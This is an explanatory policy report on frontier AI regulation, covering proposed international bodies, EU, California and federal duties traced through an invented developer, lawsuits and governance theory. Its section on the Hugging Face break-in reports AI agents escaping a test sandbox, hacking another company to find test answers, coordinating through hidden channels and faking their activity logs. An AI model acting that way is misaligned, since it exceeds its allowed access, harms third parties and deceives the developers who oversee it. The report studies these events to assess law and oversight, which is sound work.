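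An AI version could require countries to ban models that pose severe biological risks, make developers accept outside safety evaluations, and ensure that any AI system building its successor is strictly supervised and can be stopped. Trager argues that compliance would be easy to check at first, since anyone can read a country's laws. The body could also collect data from the cloud companies that supply frontier developers, and some developers would share information directly.

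Reading the laws would not show whether officials enforce them. Data from cloud companies would help, but some of those companies, including Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, also develop AI, so much of that data would again come from the companies under scrutiny.

Unlike Canada's board, this body would have a way to penalize poorly regulated countries. Members could refuse to import their AI services or to supply them with what they need to build AI. Trager's examples of such supplies are Dutch lithography machines, German optical equipment, South Korean memory, and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan. No country can make the most advanced chips without foreign suppliers, and he thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

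The threat is hard to believe when it is aimed at the United States. Taiwan makes most of the chips for American developers but relies on the United States for its defence, so it is very unlikely to cut off supply over Congress's failure to pass an AI safety law. Japan and South Korea depend on American protection too, and Washington can retaliate against the Netherlands with tariffs or its own controls. The money-laundering task force never faced this problem, because the United States backed it from the start and access to dollars was its strongest source of leverage. The task force has put G20 members such as Turkey and South Africa on its grey list, but never the United States or China.

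China has less to lose from such a penalty because it already can't buy many of these goods. A reward might work better, since Beijing would have a strong reason to comply if meeting the standards gave Chinese companies access to advanced chips. But the United States restricts those chips to limit China's military power, and better safety laws in China would not remove that concern.

The push for American participation is more likely to come from inside the country. In summer 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of large models, with legal authority to block their release, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI*. Hassabis told G7 leaders that he wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" that cooperated with other democracies, as quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept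 AI standards offer but make it enforceable*. If Congress passed such rules, the United States could join Trager's body with little extra burden and would have a commercial interest in holding other countries to the same standard. But China might then see Trager's body as an American project. Its foreign ministry has already dismissed Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development as fearmongering, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*.

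### Market access as leverage for middle powers

LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU countries act together, which would not require the US or China to agree. Developers could sell in these markets only if their models had passed mandatory pre-release tests and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr write that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency.

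This plan puts pressure on companies rather than on the US and Chinese governments. A developer that wants customers in India, Japan and Germany would have to pass the test whatever its own government thought, and would have little reason to prepare a less carefully tested version for customers at home. The EU already requires companies to comply with the AI Act if they want to sell in its market. A company would lose more revenue by staying out of a larger group of countries, and a single shared test would cost developers less than six different ones.

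Developers can put pressure on governments too. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. If the best models reached the group's members months late, each government would be tempted to drop the requirement. The US government could also threaten tariffs, as it has over European fines on technology companies. The group would have to stay united under both kinds of pressure, even though its members have very different interests. India and Brazil, for example, may care more about cheap access to AI than about catastrophic risk.

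The plan also does not cover every dangerous model. A company that uses a model only inside its own laboratory is not selling it, so foreign governments cannot use market access as leverage. Many Chinese models are free to download, and a government cannot easily keep their weights out of the country. It could require local cloud companies to offer only tested models, which would cover most ordinary businesses but would not stop a determined criminal. This gap is growing. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models, fell from about 70 percent to about 30 percent over the past year as cheaper Chinese models gained ground.

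Of the three proposals, this one is the most likely to change what American companies do while Trump is president, because they would lose revenue if they refused. It would have less effect on US government policy, and even less on China's.

### The EU's renewed push and the Geneva summit

The EU has resumed its push for a global agreement. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, officials in Brussels hope that Trump's losses in the November elections and voters' anger at technology companies will make one easier to reach. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

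Congress can help only indirectly, by passing a domestic law that matches what other countries want, because the president negotiates international agreements and Trump will be in office until January 2029. The G20 is also an awkward place to begin, since the United States hosts its summit in Miami in December.

A later opportunity is the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, the fifth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. There, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the risk of serious harm from frontier models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 put more emphasis on investment and economic benefits, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The New Delhi summit followed a year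 later. None of these declarations is binding.

LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to arrive in Geneva with a common safety agenda and clear "red lines", meaning things no developer may do. They accept agreement will be difficult but point to earlier cooperation on nuclear safety, pandemics and climate change. If the United States refuses to sign, as it did in Paris, the other countries could still apply a joint testing requirement in their own markets.

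## One model and one incident followed through all the rules

A frontier developer often has to follow state, federal and EU rules for the same model. The example here is an invented company in San Francisco with an annual turnover of $30 billion. It sells in the EU and rents some of its computing power from a Malaysian-owned data centre. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice and the White House accord, and it lets the Commerce Department's testing office examine its models. It now plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, thirty times the EU's threshold and three times California's.

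Training this model would take about 88 days on 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. The training run would pass the EU's compute threshold on the third day and California's on the thirtieth.

### A model above both thresholds

The rules on chips apply mainly to companies other than the developer. The owner of the Malaysian data centre needs a US licence to import more H100s, and its supplier has to find out who rents them. The developer would have to show that no Chinese company owns or controls it. Its use of the chips does not count towards the limit on Chinese customers, unless it trains or provides models for a Chinese company.

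Nobody has to approve the training run. The developer must notify the European Commission, probably before training begins, that the model will cross the EU's threshold. California treats the company as a frontier developer once the run starts but does not require it to report the run.

The company's own engineers will probably use the finished model first, perhaps for months. California requires the company to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that a law that calls for risk assessments without setting minimum requirements gives companies a reason to do fewer or weaker ones.

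Developers face the most paperwork when they release a model, but they still don't need anyone's permission. It is also hard for outsiders to prove that a developer broke the rules. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated California's law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI disputed the allegation (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

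| Step | Binding duties | Promises and requests | Supervisor | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Supplier and data centre need licences and must check customers | None specific to chips | Bureau of Industry and Security | Twice the value of the sale; 20 years in prison for wilful breaches |
| Training | Notify the Commission | Monitor the model for dangerous behaviour | AI Office | $900 million |
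| Internal use | Follow the company's own safety framework; send California risk summaries | Independent audit of internal controls | California's emergency office and attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| Release | EU documentation and risk assessment; California transparency report | Give federal testers access 30 days before | AI Office; California's attorney general | $900 million in the EU; $1 million per violation in California |
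| Monitoring | Report serious incidents to the EU and California | Report incidents to the White House's Super Intelligence Force | AI Office; California's emergency office and attorney general | $900 million in the EU; $1 million per violation in California |

The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of turnover, equals about eleven days of this company's revenue. California's maximum, $1 million per violation, equals less than 18 minutes of revenue, and the state would have to prove 900 violations to reach the EU's figure. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act, so the actual difference could be much smaller.

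Losing the European market could cost the company more than either penalty. If it earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, about eight weeks of a ban on all its models there would cost as much as the maximum fine.

### A model between the thresholds

Suppose the company's next model takes only 5 × 10^25 operations, or about 15 days on the same chips, and is more capable than the larger one. This is plausible because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 stayed below 10^26. The company's promises do not depend on compute, so they remain the same, but its duties in California mostly disappear.

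| Step | Binding duties that remain | Supervisor | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | All | Bureau of Industry and Security | Unchanged |
| Training | Notify the Commission | AI Office | $900 million |
| Internal use | Protect whistleblowers and keep an anonymous reporting channel | California's courts and attorney general | Depends on the case |
| Release | EU documentation and risk assessment | AI Office | $900 million |
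| Monitoring | Report serious incidents to the EU | AI Office | $900 million |

The whistleblower rules still apply only because the company has trained a larger model before. New York's law will not cover this model either when it takes effect in January, because it uses the same compute threshold.

A public promise to apply the safety framework to every model could fill part of the gap, since a state could sue the company for deception if it broke that promise.

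### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into it during an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to see what the models could do without them.

The agents ran in a sandbox with one connection to the outside, an internal service that fetched software packages. On 9 July they began to exploit an unknown flaw in that service. They then moved from one of the company's research computers to another until they found one connected to the internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

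Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents expected to find the answers to the test on its servers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that they got in through two flaws in the software that processes datasets, and that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. The company found that they had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to hacking tests. Mission Local reported that around 700 agents took part in the attack and coordinated through a hidden message board.

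Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on 13 July and announced it three days later without knowing who was responsible. According to sources cited in Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI did not realise its own agent was responsible until about a week after the attack, by which time the FBI already knew of the break-in. The two companies first discussed the incident around 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly the next day. OpenAI said the Reuters report had "several inaccuracies" but did not name any.

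It could have noticed earlier. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher later found OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and begun probing the site on 13 May. Researchers saw no evidence that the May probing led to a breach.

OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the incident. But it let them examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, Mission Local reported. The public therefore knows much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June.

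### Which authorities OpenAI had to tell

California's law lists four kinds of incident that a developer must report. Three require death, injury or catastrophic damage, so only the fourth, deception, could apply here. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, broke it into three conditions. The models must have deceived their developer, the deception must have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and the episode must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

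KQED read the exclusion for tests as covering the whole evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and their reading is closer to the text, because OpenAI was testing for hacking rather than deception. They were less sure that the agents had hidden anything from OpenAI. METR later reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. The condition about catastrophic risk remains the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the known losses were small.

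Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office had already told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the law would have required little more than a date and a short description.

The EU's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" applied in July, although the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August. The Code of Practice gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI told them about the incident before it became public. If OpenAI discovered its role around 20 July, it met the deadline. But the five days start only when a developer learns of the breach, so one that monitors its agents badly has longer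 to report.

| Authority | Did OpenAI have to tell it? | Deadline | What the authority could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's emergency office | No, in the office's view | 15 days from discovery for a reportable incident | Review the report; the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a failure to file |
| EU's AI Office | Probably, but lawyers disagree | Without undue delay; five days under the Code | Ask questions in July; since 2 August, demand information, evaluate models and seek fines |
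| New York's AI office | No, its law starts on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours once the law applies | Nothing under that law |
| FBI | No | None | Investigate a possible crime |

New York and Illinois define a reportable incident as California does, so their laws would probably not have required a report either. A criminal case would also be difficult, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably have violated the act.

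### The dispute over tests that escape

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some lawyers conclude the Act did not cover these incidents. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules to testing itself, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

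The Commission has the better practical argument, because it makes no difference to a victim whether the model was on sale. Its reading of the text is less certain, since a court might decide that an accident in a test is still part of the test. OpenAI's position seems weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because the company described only the other as unreleased. A court may also have to decide whether the Commission can fine a company for something it did in July, before the power to fine began.

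The Commission has continued to ask questions. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in November that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

One late discovery was that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring to exchange messages. OpenAI eventually filed an incident report with the Commission, but a spokesman would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A report sent months after OpenAI knew of the takeover would be hard to describe as prompt.

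### California's lawsuit under older laws

The strongest response in the United States came through general law. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair and fraudulent business practices. He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

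Bonta's complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 cases. It also describes an agent that escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, yet the run continued for two hours before anyone intervened. No court has tested these allegations.

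The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. For eighty incidents, the two would owe a combined $400,000. But the suit also accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about its testing. If the court counted each misled customer as a violation, 400,000 customers would cost each entity $1 billion. The older law could then produce a larger penalty than California's frontier law, which has a higher maximum per violation but far fewer violations to count.

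Bonta also asked the court to order OpenAI to make its testing and development safe. Such an order could control how the company handles unreleased models, something the frontier law leaves largely to the developer. But it would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would have to decide what safe testing involves without a technical standard.

### Liability, consumer protection and securities law

Other claims concern harm to people who use chatbots. PPC Land (2026) reported that in June Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on claims including negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices, seeking up to $10,000 per violation. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability for a defective product, the plaintiff must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was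 careless.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* adds that eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. OpenAI also faces more than 30 private lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Each case may take years, but the prospect of damages gives a developer a reason to be careful now. That reason is weaker for catastrophic risks, because a disaster could cost more than the company is worth.

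Consumer protection law also covers ordinary commercial promises. In November a judge let a lawsuit proceed over Anthropic's advertising of how much subscribers could use Claude (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*). The case has little to do with severe risk, but it shows that customers can sue a frontier developer over quite a small complaint.

Securities law would apply too if the invented company sold shares to the public. Investors could sue if the company told them its agents were under control while hiding repeated escapes.

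California also used corporate law to regulate OpenAI. Bonta approved the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. OpenAI made this commitment because it needed the state's approval, and the state has no similar leverage over most of OpenAI's competitors.

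### The calls for a slowdown and the antitrust suit

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, in federal court. They argue that a joint slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company may slow down by itself.

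US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. But the subscribers would have to prove an actual agreement, and four executives who praise an idea in public may not have made one. The subscribers would also have to show that the slowdown happened and harmed them.

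The court has not ruled on these questions. On 16 November the judge refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from the rest, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That decision keeps the companies in one case but does not mean the subscribers are right.

Amodei had expected the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety discussions. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one. Both positions make sense, because sharing a method for testing models is much less risky than agreeing on when to release them. The government showed little interest in helping. *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

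### Whether the calls prove competitive pressure

The leaders' statements fit the theory that companies would like to go slower but fear falling behind. So does a July statement in which senior employees at several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. These employees know their companies' plans, and admitting to unsafe haste could embarrass their employers.

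They also have something to gain, because a joint slowdown would preserve the current leaders' position. Amodei's essay mentioned widening the American lead over China. The state newspaper China Daily objected that the members had written the club's rules before saying who would be invited. A company can also advertise a model by calling it too dangerous to release.

Companies' actions are better evidence. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger limits. We would expect this under strong competition, but a company might also drop such a promise because it came to think the limit was badly chosen.

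After the break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A leading company can therefore slow down alone, at least briefly. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in the same article said that only the leaders were in a position to, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" Companies are probably under real pressure not to slow down, but not so much that they have no choice.

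OpenAI also asked California to extend its frontier law to cover models during training and evaluation, including when their conduct could breach another company's security. It had opposed Senator Scott Wiener's first safety bill, SB 1047. Even if the request was partly public relations, the rule would help because it would bind competitors that might not slow down voluntarily.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

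Governments can also change the competition by choosing which companies to buy from. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

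The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models created a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, while Anthropic was seeking a new hearing.

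Anthropic could lose defence business to its competitors because of the designation. The designation also shows other developers that they may lose a large customer if they insist on limits. No safety law required Anthropic to give up its restrictions, but the government's buying power put pressure on it to do so. Anthropic also suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with federal export rules. The government has some control over the AI race because it can take away a developer's customers or interrupt its sales.

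### Unregulated, over-regulated or partly regulated

People who call frontier AI unregulated can point to the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither California's frontier law nor any federal law required OpenAI to report it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs California's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the state's law, Mission Local reported. On this view, the existing rules mostly lead companies to produce documents, and companies still decide what to build.

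Those who think there is too much regulation point first to the number of authorities. The invented company answers to Brussels and California, will soon answer to New York and Illinois, and can face lawsuits from any state. Some of the information these rules require is also valuable. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI challenged a state law on disclosing training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A company may also face an antitrust suit for discussing with competitors how to slow AI development.

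The third description is competition under partial rules, in which companies compete under duties that cover some steps and models much better than others. This description fits the whole process best, though not every step.

The complaint about over-regulation is somewhat justified for chips, at least for the Malaysian data centre, which needs a licence even to serve local customers. The American developer that rents from it faces few restrictions. The rules on release and monitoring are best described as partial. The EU covers both the larger and the smaller model, California covers only the larger one, and neither has to approve a model before customers can use it.

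California partly regulates internal use of the larger model, since it receives summaries and can enforce the company's own framework. Internal use of the smaller model is almost unregulated in the United States, apart from whistleblower protection and general law. The Commission can intervene if a test escapes and affects Europe, but the damage may already have happened by then.

The word "unregulated" best describes the decision to train. The invented company must notify Brussels, but it needs no authority's approval for the run, and no rule limits how large the run is or how soon the next one follows. No rule in force sets the pace of development as a whole, either. Export controls can slow companies that lack chips, and a court could restrict one company's testing, but a developer with enough chips and money is allowed to train as fast as it can.

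## How governments and companies contest which level decides

Some of these gaps persist because governments disagree about who should fill them. The Trump administration wants to stop California from regulating frontier developers, and it rejects the kind of international institution that 20 other countries want to explore. Governments have tried to move authority in five main ways.

| Means | Case | What its user gained | How others responded |
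|---|---|---|---|
| A higher level displaces a lower one | The Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws | Colorado weakened its law and a Utah bill died, but no court is known to have struck down a state law | States kept legislating, and six senators introduced a bill to cancel Trump's order |
| A government reaches beyond its borders | The US rule on remote access to chips | Influence over foreign data centres that US officials have no power to enter | Malaysia began to collect its own data on chip imports |
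| A state stays out of a higher level | The US vote against the UN's scientific panel | Little, since the panel cannot bind anyone | The General Assembly appointed the panel anyway |
| A lower level acts first and others copy it | California's SB 53 | Its definitions became a model for New York and Congress | The sponsors in Congress proposed to displace the law they had copied |
| A public body hands the detail to private ones | The European Commission's request for AI standards | Technical expertise that it lacked | The standards came late, and lawmakers postponed the rules that relied on them |

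Displacement is the most powerful of these means because it can end a rule, but the president needs a statute that Congress has not passed. The administration made some progress without one, since a lawsuit or a hostile letter puts pressure on a state even if it doesn't change the law. The senators' bill, the GUARDRAILS Act, would block Trump's order so that states don't lose federal money over their AI laws, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026).

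California's SB 53, in the text published by AGORA, also overrides any rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that a city or county has adopted since January 2025. But it lets the state's emergency office accept a federal rule on incident reports in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that opts for the federal rule and then breaks it also violates California law, so the state can still enforce the requirement.

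A government can apply its rules abroad without foreign consent, but it cannot stop other governments from doing the same, as China did with its suspended rule on rare earths.

### General governments and single-task bodies

The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks, in *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (2003), describe two ways to divide authority. In Type I, governments are nested in a few levels, as California is within the United States. Each government handles many subjects, and a person belongs to only one at each level. In Type II, each body has a single task, such as writing technical standards. There can be any number of these bodies, their memberships overlap, and their founders can redesign them fairly easily.

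Both types address the difficulty of coordinating authorities, which grows with their number. A society can keep the number small or give each authority a task that barely affects the others.

Hooghe and Marks expect single-task bodies to depend on general governments for their legal framework, and the AI cases support this. The European standard on quality management had no legal effect under the AI Act until the Commission cited it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, private verification organisations would need a federal licence, which they would lose if they became too close to the industry or their methods became obsolete. The White House accord also relies on private auditors, but no government backs them, so nobody can replace a lax one.

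The theory fits less well in two places. First, frontier safety has more than a minor effect on others. In the EU, for example, late standards helped to delay a law. Second, neither type describes authority over another country's citizens. The Malaysian data centre owner who needs an American licence, for example, does not belong to the United States at any level.

### Whether EU rules spread through the market

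The law professor Anu Bradford's theory of the "Brussels effect" explains how EU rules spread to places where the EU has no authority. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes its two forms. In the de facto effect, companies apply an EU rule to all their products. Bradford expects them to do this when the EU market is too large to leave and a separate European product would cost too much. In the de jure effect, other governments copy the rule into their own laws.

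Greenleaf points out in *EU AI Act* that the term "Brussels effect" is often used loosely. It helps to distinguish voluntary adoption from direct legal duties. A Californian developer that assesses its model's risks because it sells the model in France is obeying EU law. The market has spread the rule only if the developer voluntarily gives customers in Texas the same protection.

Frontier models partly meet Bradford's conditions. Training is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for Europe, and one set of safety tests can serve every market. Developers can much more easily vary release dates, filters and reports between markets. Meta, for example, withheld a model from the EU in 2024. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company told the Commission about the break-in, while California's emergency office did not think the state's law required a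 report.

A Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies gives some idea of how far the AI Act has spread. As reported by Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo*, 13 percent of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 percent cited the Act, and 47 percent of the companies that cited it had their headquarters outside the EU. Multiplying these figures gives

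2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

or about 3 percent of the sample. The foundation itself calls the effect visible but "not yet broad-based".

Even this number probably overstates voluntary adoption. Hajdari writes that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but many may have to comply because they sell AI in the EU. Citing a law in a company report is also easier than applying it, and only 12.4 percent of all the companies had a policy requiring human review of individual AI decisions. Very few of the companies can be frontier developers, so the study is better evidence about businesses that use AI.

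*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that the theory has turned from a description into a claim that Europe deserves to set the rules. Companies comply to keep customers and control costs, so their compliance does not show that people elsewhere accept European values. This is a fair objection to how EU officials use the theory, but it does not affect the prediction that companies will comply.

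Crum doubts the prediction too, because AI's risks are more uncertain than those of earlier digital products and much of the AI Act is open-ended. He expects something closer to what Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call "experimentalist governance". In their theory, governments that face the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch the results and borrow what seems to work, without a central authority.

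### Who copied whom

If the de jure effect were strong, American frontier laws should resemble the EU's Code of Practice. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter hoped for this. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called the chapter a possible "starting point for global standards". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thought the chapter might shape what the world expects of developers.

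| | SB 53 | Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Large-scale harm, with no fixed number | Same figures as SB 53 |
| Danger thresholds | Developer sets them | Developer sets and justifies them, and estimates when it will pass the next one | Developer sets them, subject to federal minimum requirements for frameworks |
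| Changes to the safety framework | Published with reasons within 30 days | Recorded in a changelog | Reasons published within 30 days |
| First incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Later incident reports | Optional | Every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolution | Optional amendments |

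The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk matches California's almost word for word. Both include theft "by false pretense" among the crimes a model might commit, and both exclude a fall in a company's share value from property damage. Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have chosen these details independently.

The bill's 72-hour deadline and registration of large developers follow New York's law, and its yearly audit resembles Illinois's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the bill's June draft already "closely track[ed]" the three state laws. The drafters also made changes, such as dropping California's condition that a theft of model weights counts as an incident only if someone is hurt.

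The Code has the same main parts as SB 53, including a safety framework, outside evaluators and protection of model weights, but little of the same wording. Signatories to the Code also send the regulator a detailed report before they put a model on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, while the American texts rely mainly on published reports. California's single 15-day limit is longer than most of the incident deadlines in the table, which come from Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

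California and the EU probably both took the general design from AI companies' own documents. California could instead have borrowed it from the EU, which published the Code two months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, but this is less likely. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford study, compared the Code's third draft with safety frameworks and other public documents from more than a dozen AI companies. For most of the safety measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. These passages don't prove that the companies did what they described, but they show that regulators in both places could start from the industry's own texts.

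This pattern fits experimentalism better than the Brussels effect. Ideas moved from companies to California and Brussels, and from three states to Congress. SB 53 provides for more borrowing by requiring California's Department of Technology to consider thresholds in federal rules and international standards when it reviews the law's definitions. But under experimentalism, governments should also learn from one another's results, and there are few results yet.

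### Whether competing governments weaken their rules

An older theory predicts that governments will weaken their rules to attract business. The law professor William Cary complained in 1974 of a "race for the bottom" in American company law, led by Delaware. A company can choose Delaware's law by incorporating there, even if it does all its business elsewhere. States that want incorporation fees therefore have a reason to please managers.

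AI developers cannot easily choose which state's law applies to them. New York's law will cover a large developer that deploys a frontier model in the state, so the developer could not escape it by moving its headquarters to Texas. We should therefore expect states to do little to weaken their laws to compete for developers, and that is mostly what happened. Illinois added an audit, and New York set a shorter reporting deadline. New York also cut its penalties and dropped its ban on risky releases, but it did this to match California rather than undercut it. Colorado's retreat was the clearest, and it came under federal pressure rather than from competition with other states.

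The prediction is more accurate for competition between countries. The White House cites the "global AI race" as a reason to limit state laws, and negotiators softened the Council of Europe's treaty to keep the United States involved. But the EU left its rules for frontier models in place when it postponed other parts of the AI Act, and China already requires clearance for public chatbots. Competition seems to discourage governments from adopting strict new rules more often than it leads them to repeal old ones.

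### One international institution or several

In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Kal Raustiala and David Victor used the term "regime complex" for a group of institutions that cover the same subject, with none ranking above the others. They expected governments to take each issue to whichever institution suited them, a practice known as forum shopping, and rules to conflict where institutions overlap.

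Forum shopping is common in international AI governance. China has founded its own organisation, Trump prefers to deal with Xi directly, and EU officials are working through the G7, the G20 and the UN at once. Conflicts between rules are rarer, because most of these institutions impose no duties on developers. Gaps are the larger problem. For example, neither the Council of Europe's treaty nor the UN's new bodies cover military AI. The theory doesn't describe the dispute inside the United States, where a valid federal law outranks a state one.

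Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether a single institution would govern AI better than several. One argument in favour is that a single institution can be more powerful. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Separate institutions can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol succeeded in protecting the ozone layer, but it encouraged the use of substitute chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. A single institution is also cheaper for small countries and civil society groups, which cannot afford to attend every meeting when there are several.

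Their main arguments against are these:

- **Speed.** In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. From 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on 38 percent.
- **Fragility.** Lobbyists have only one institution to win over, and a public failure could discredit later attempts.
- **Participation.** An institution with strict rules attracts fewer members. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and it later left anyway.

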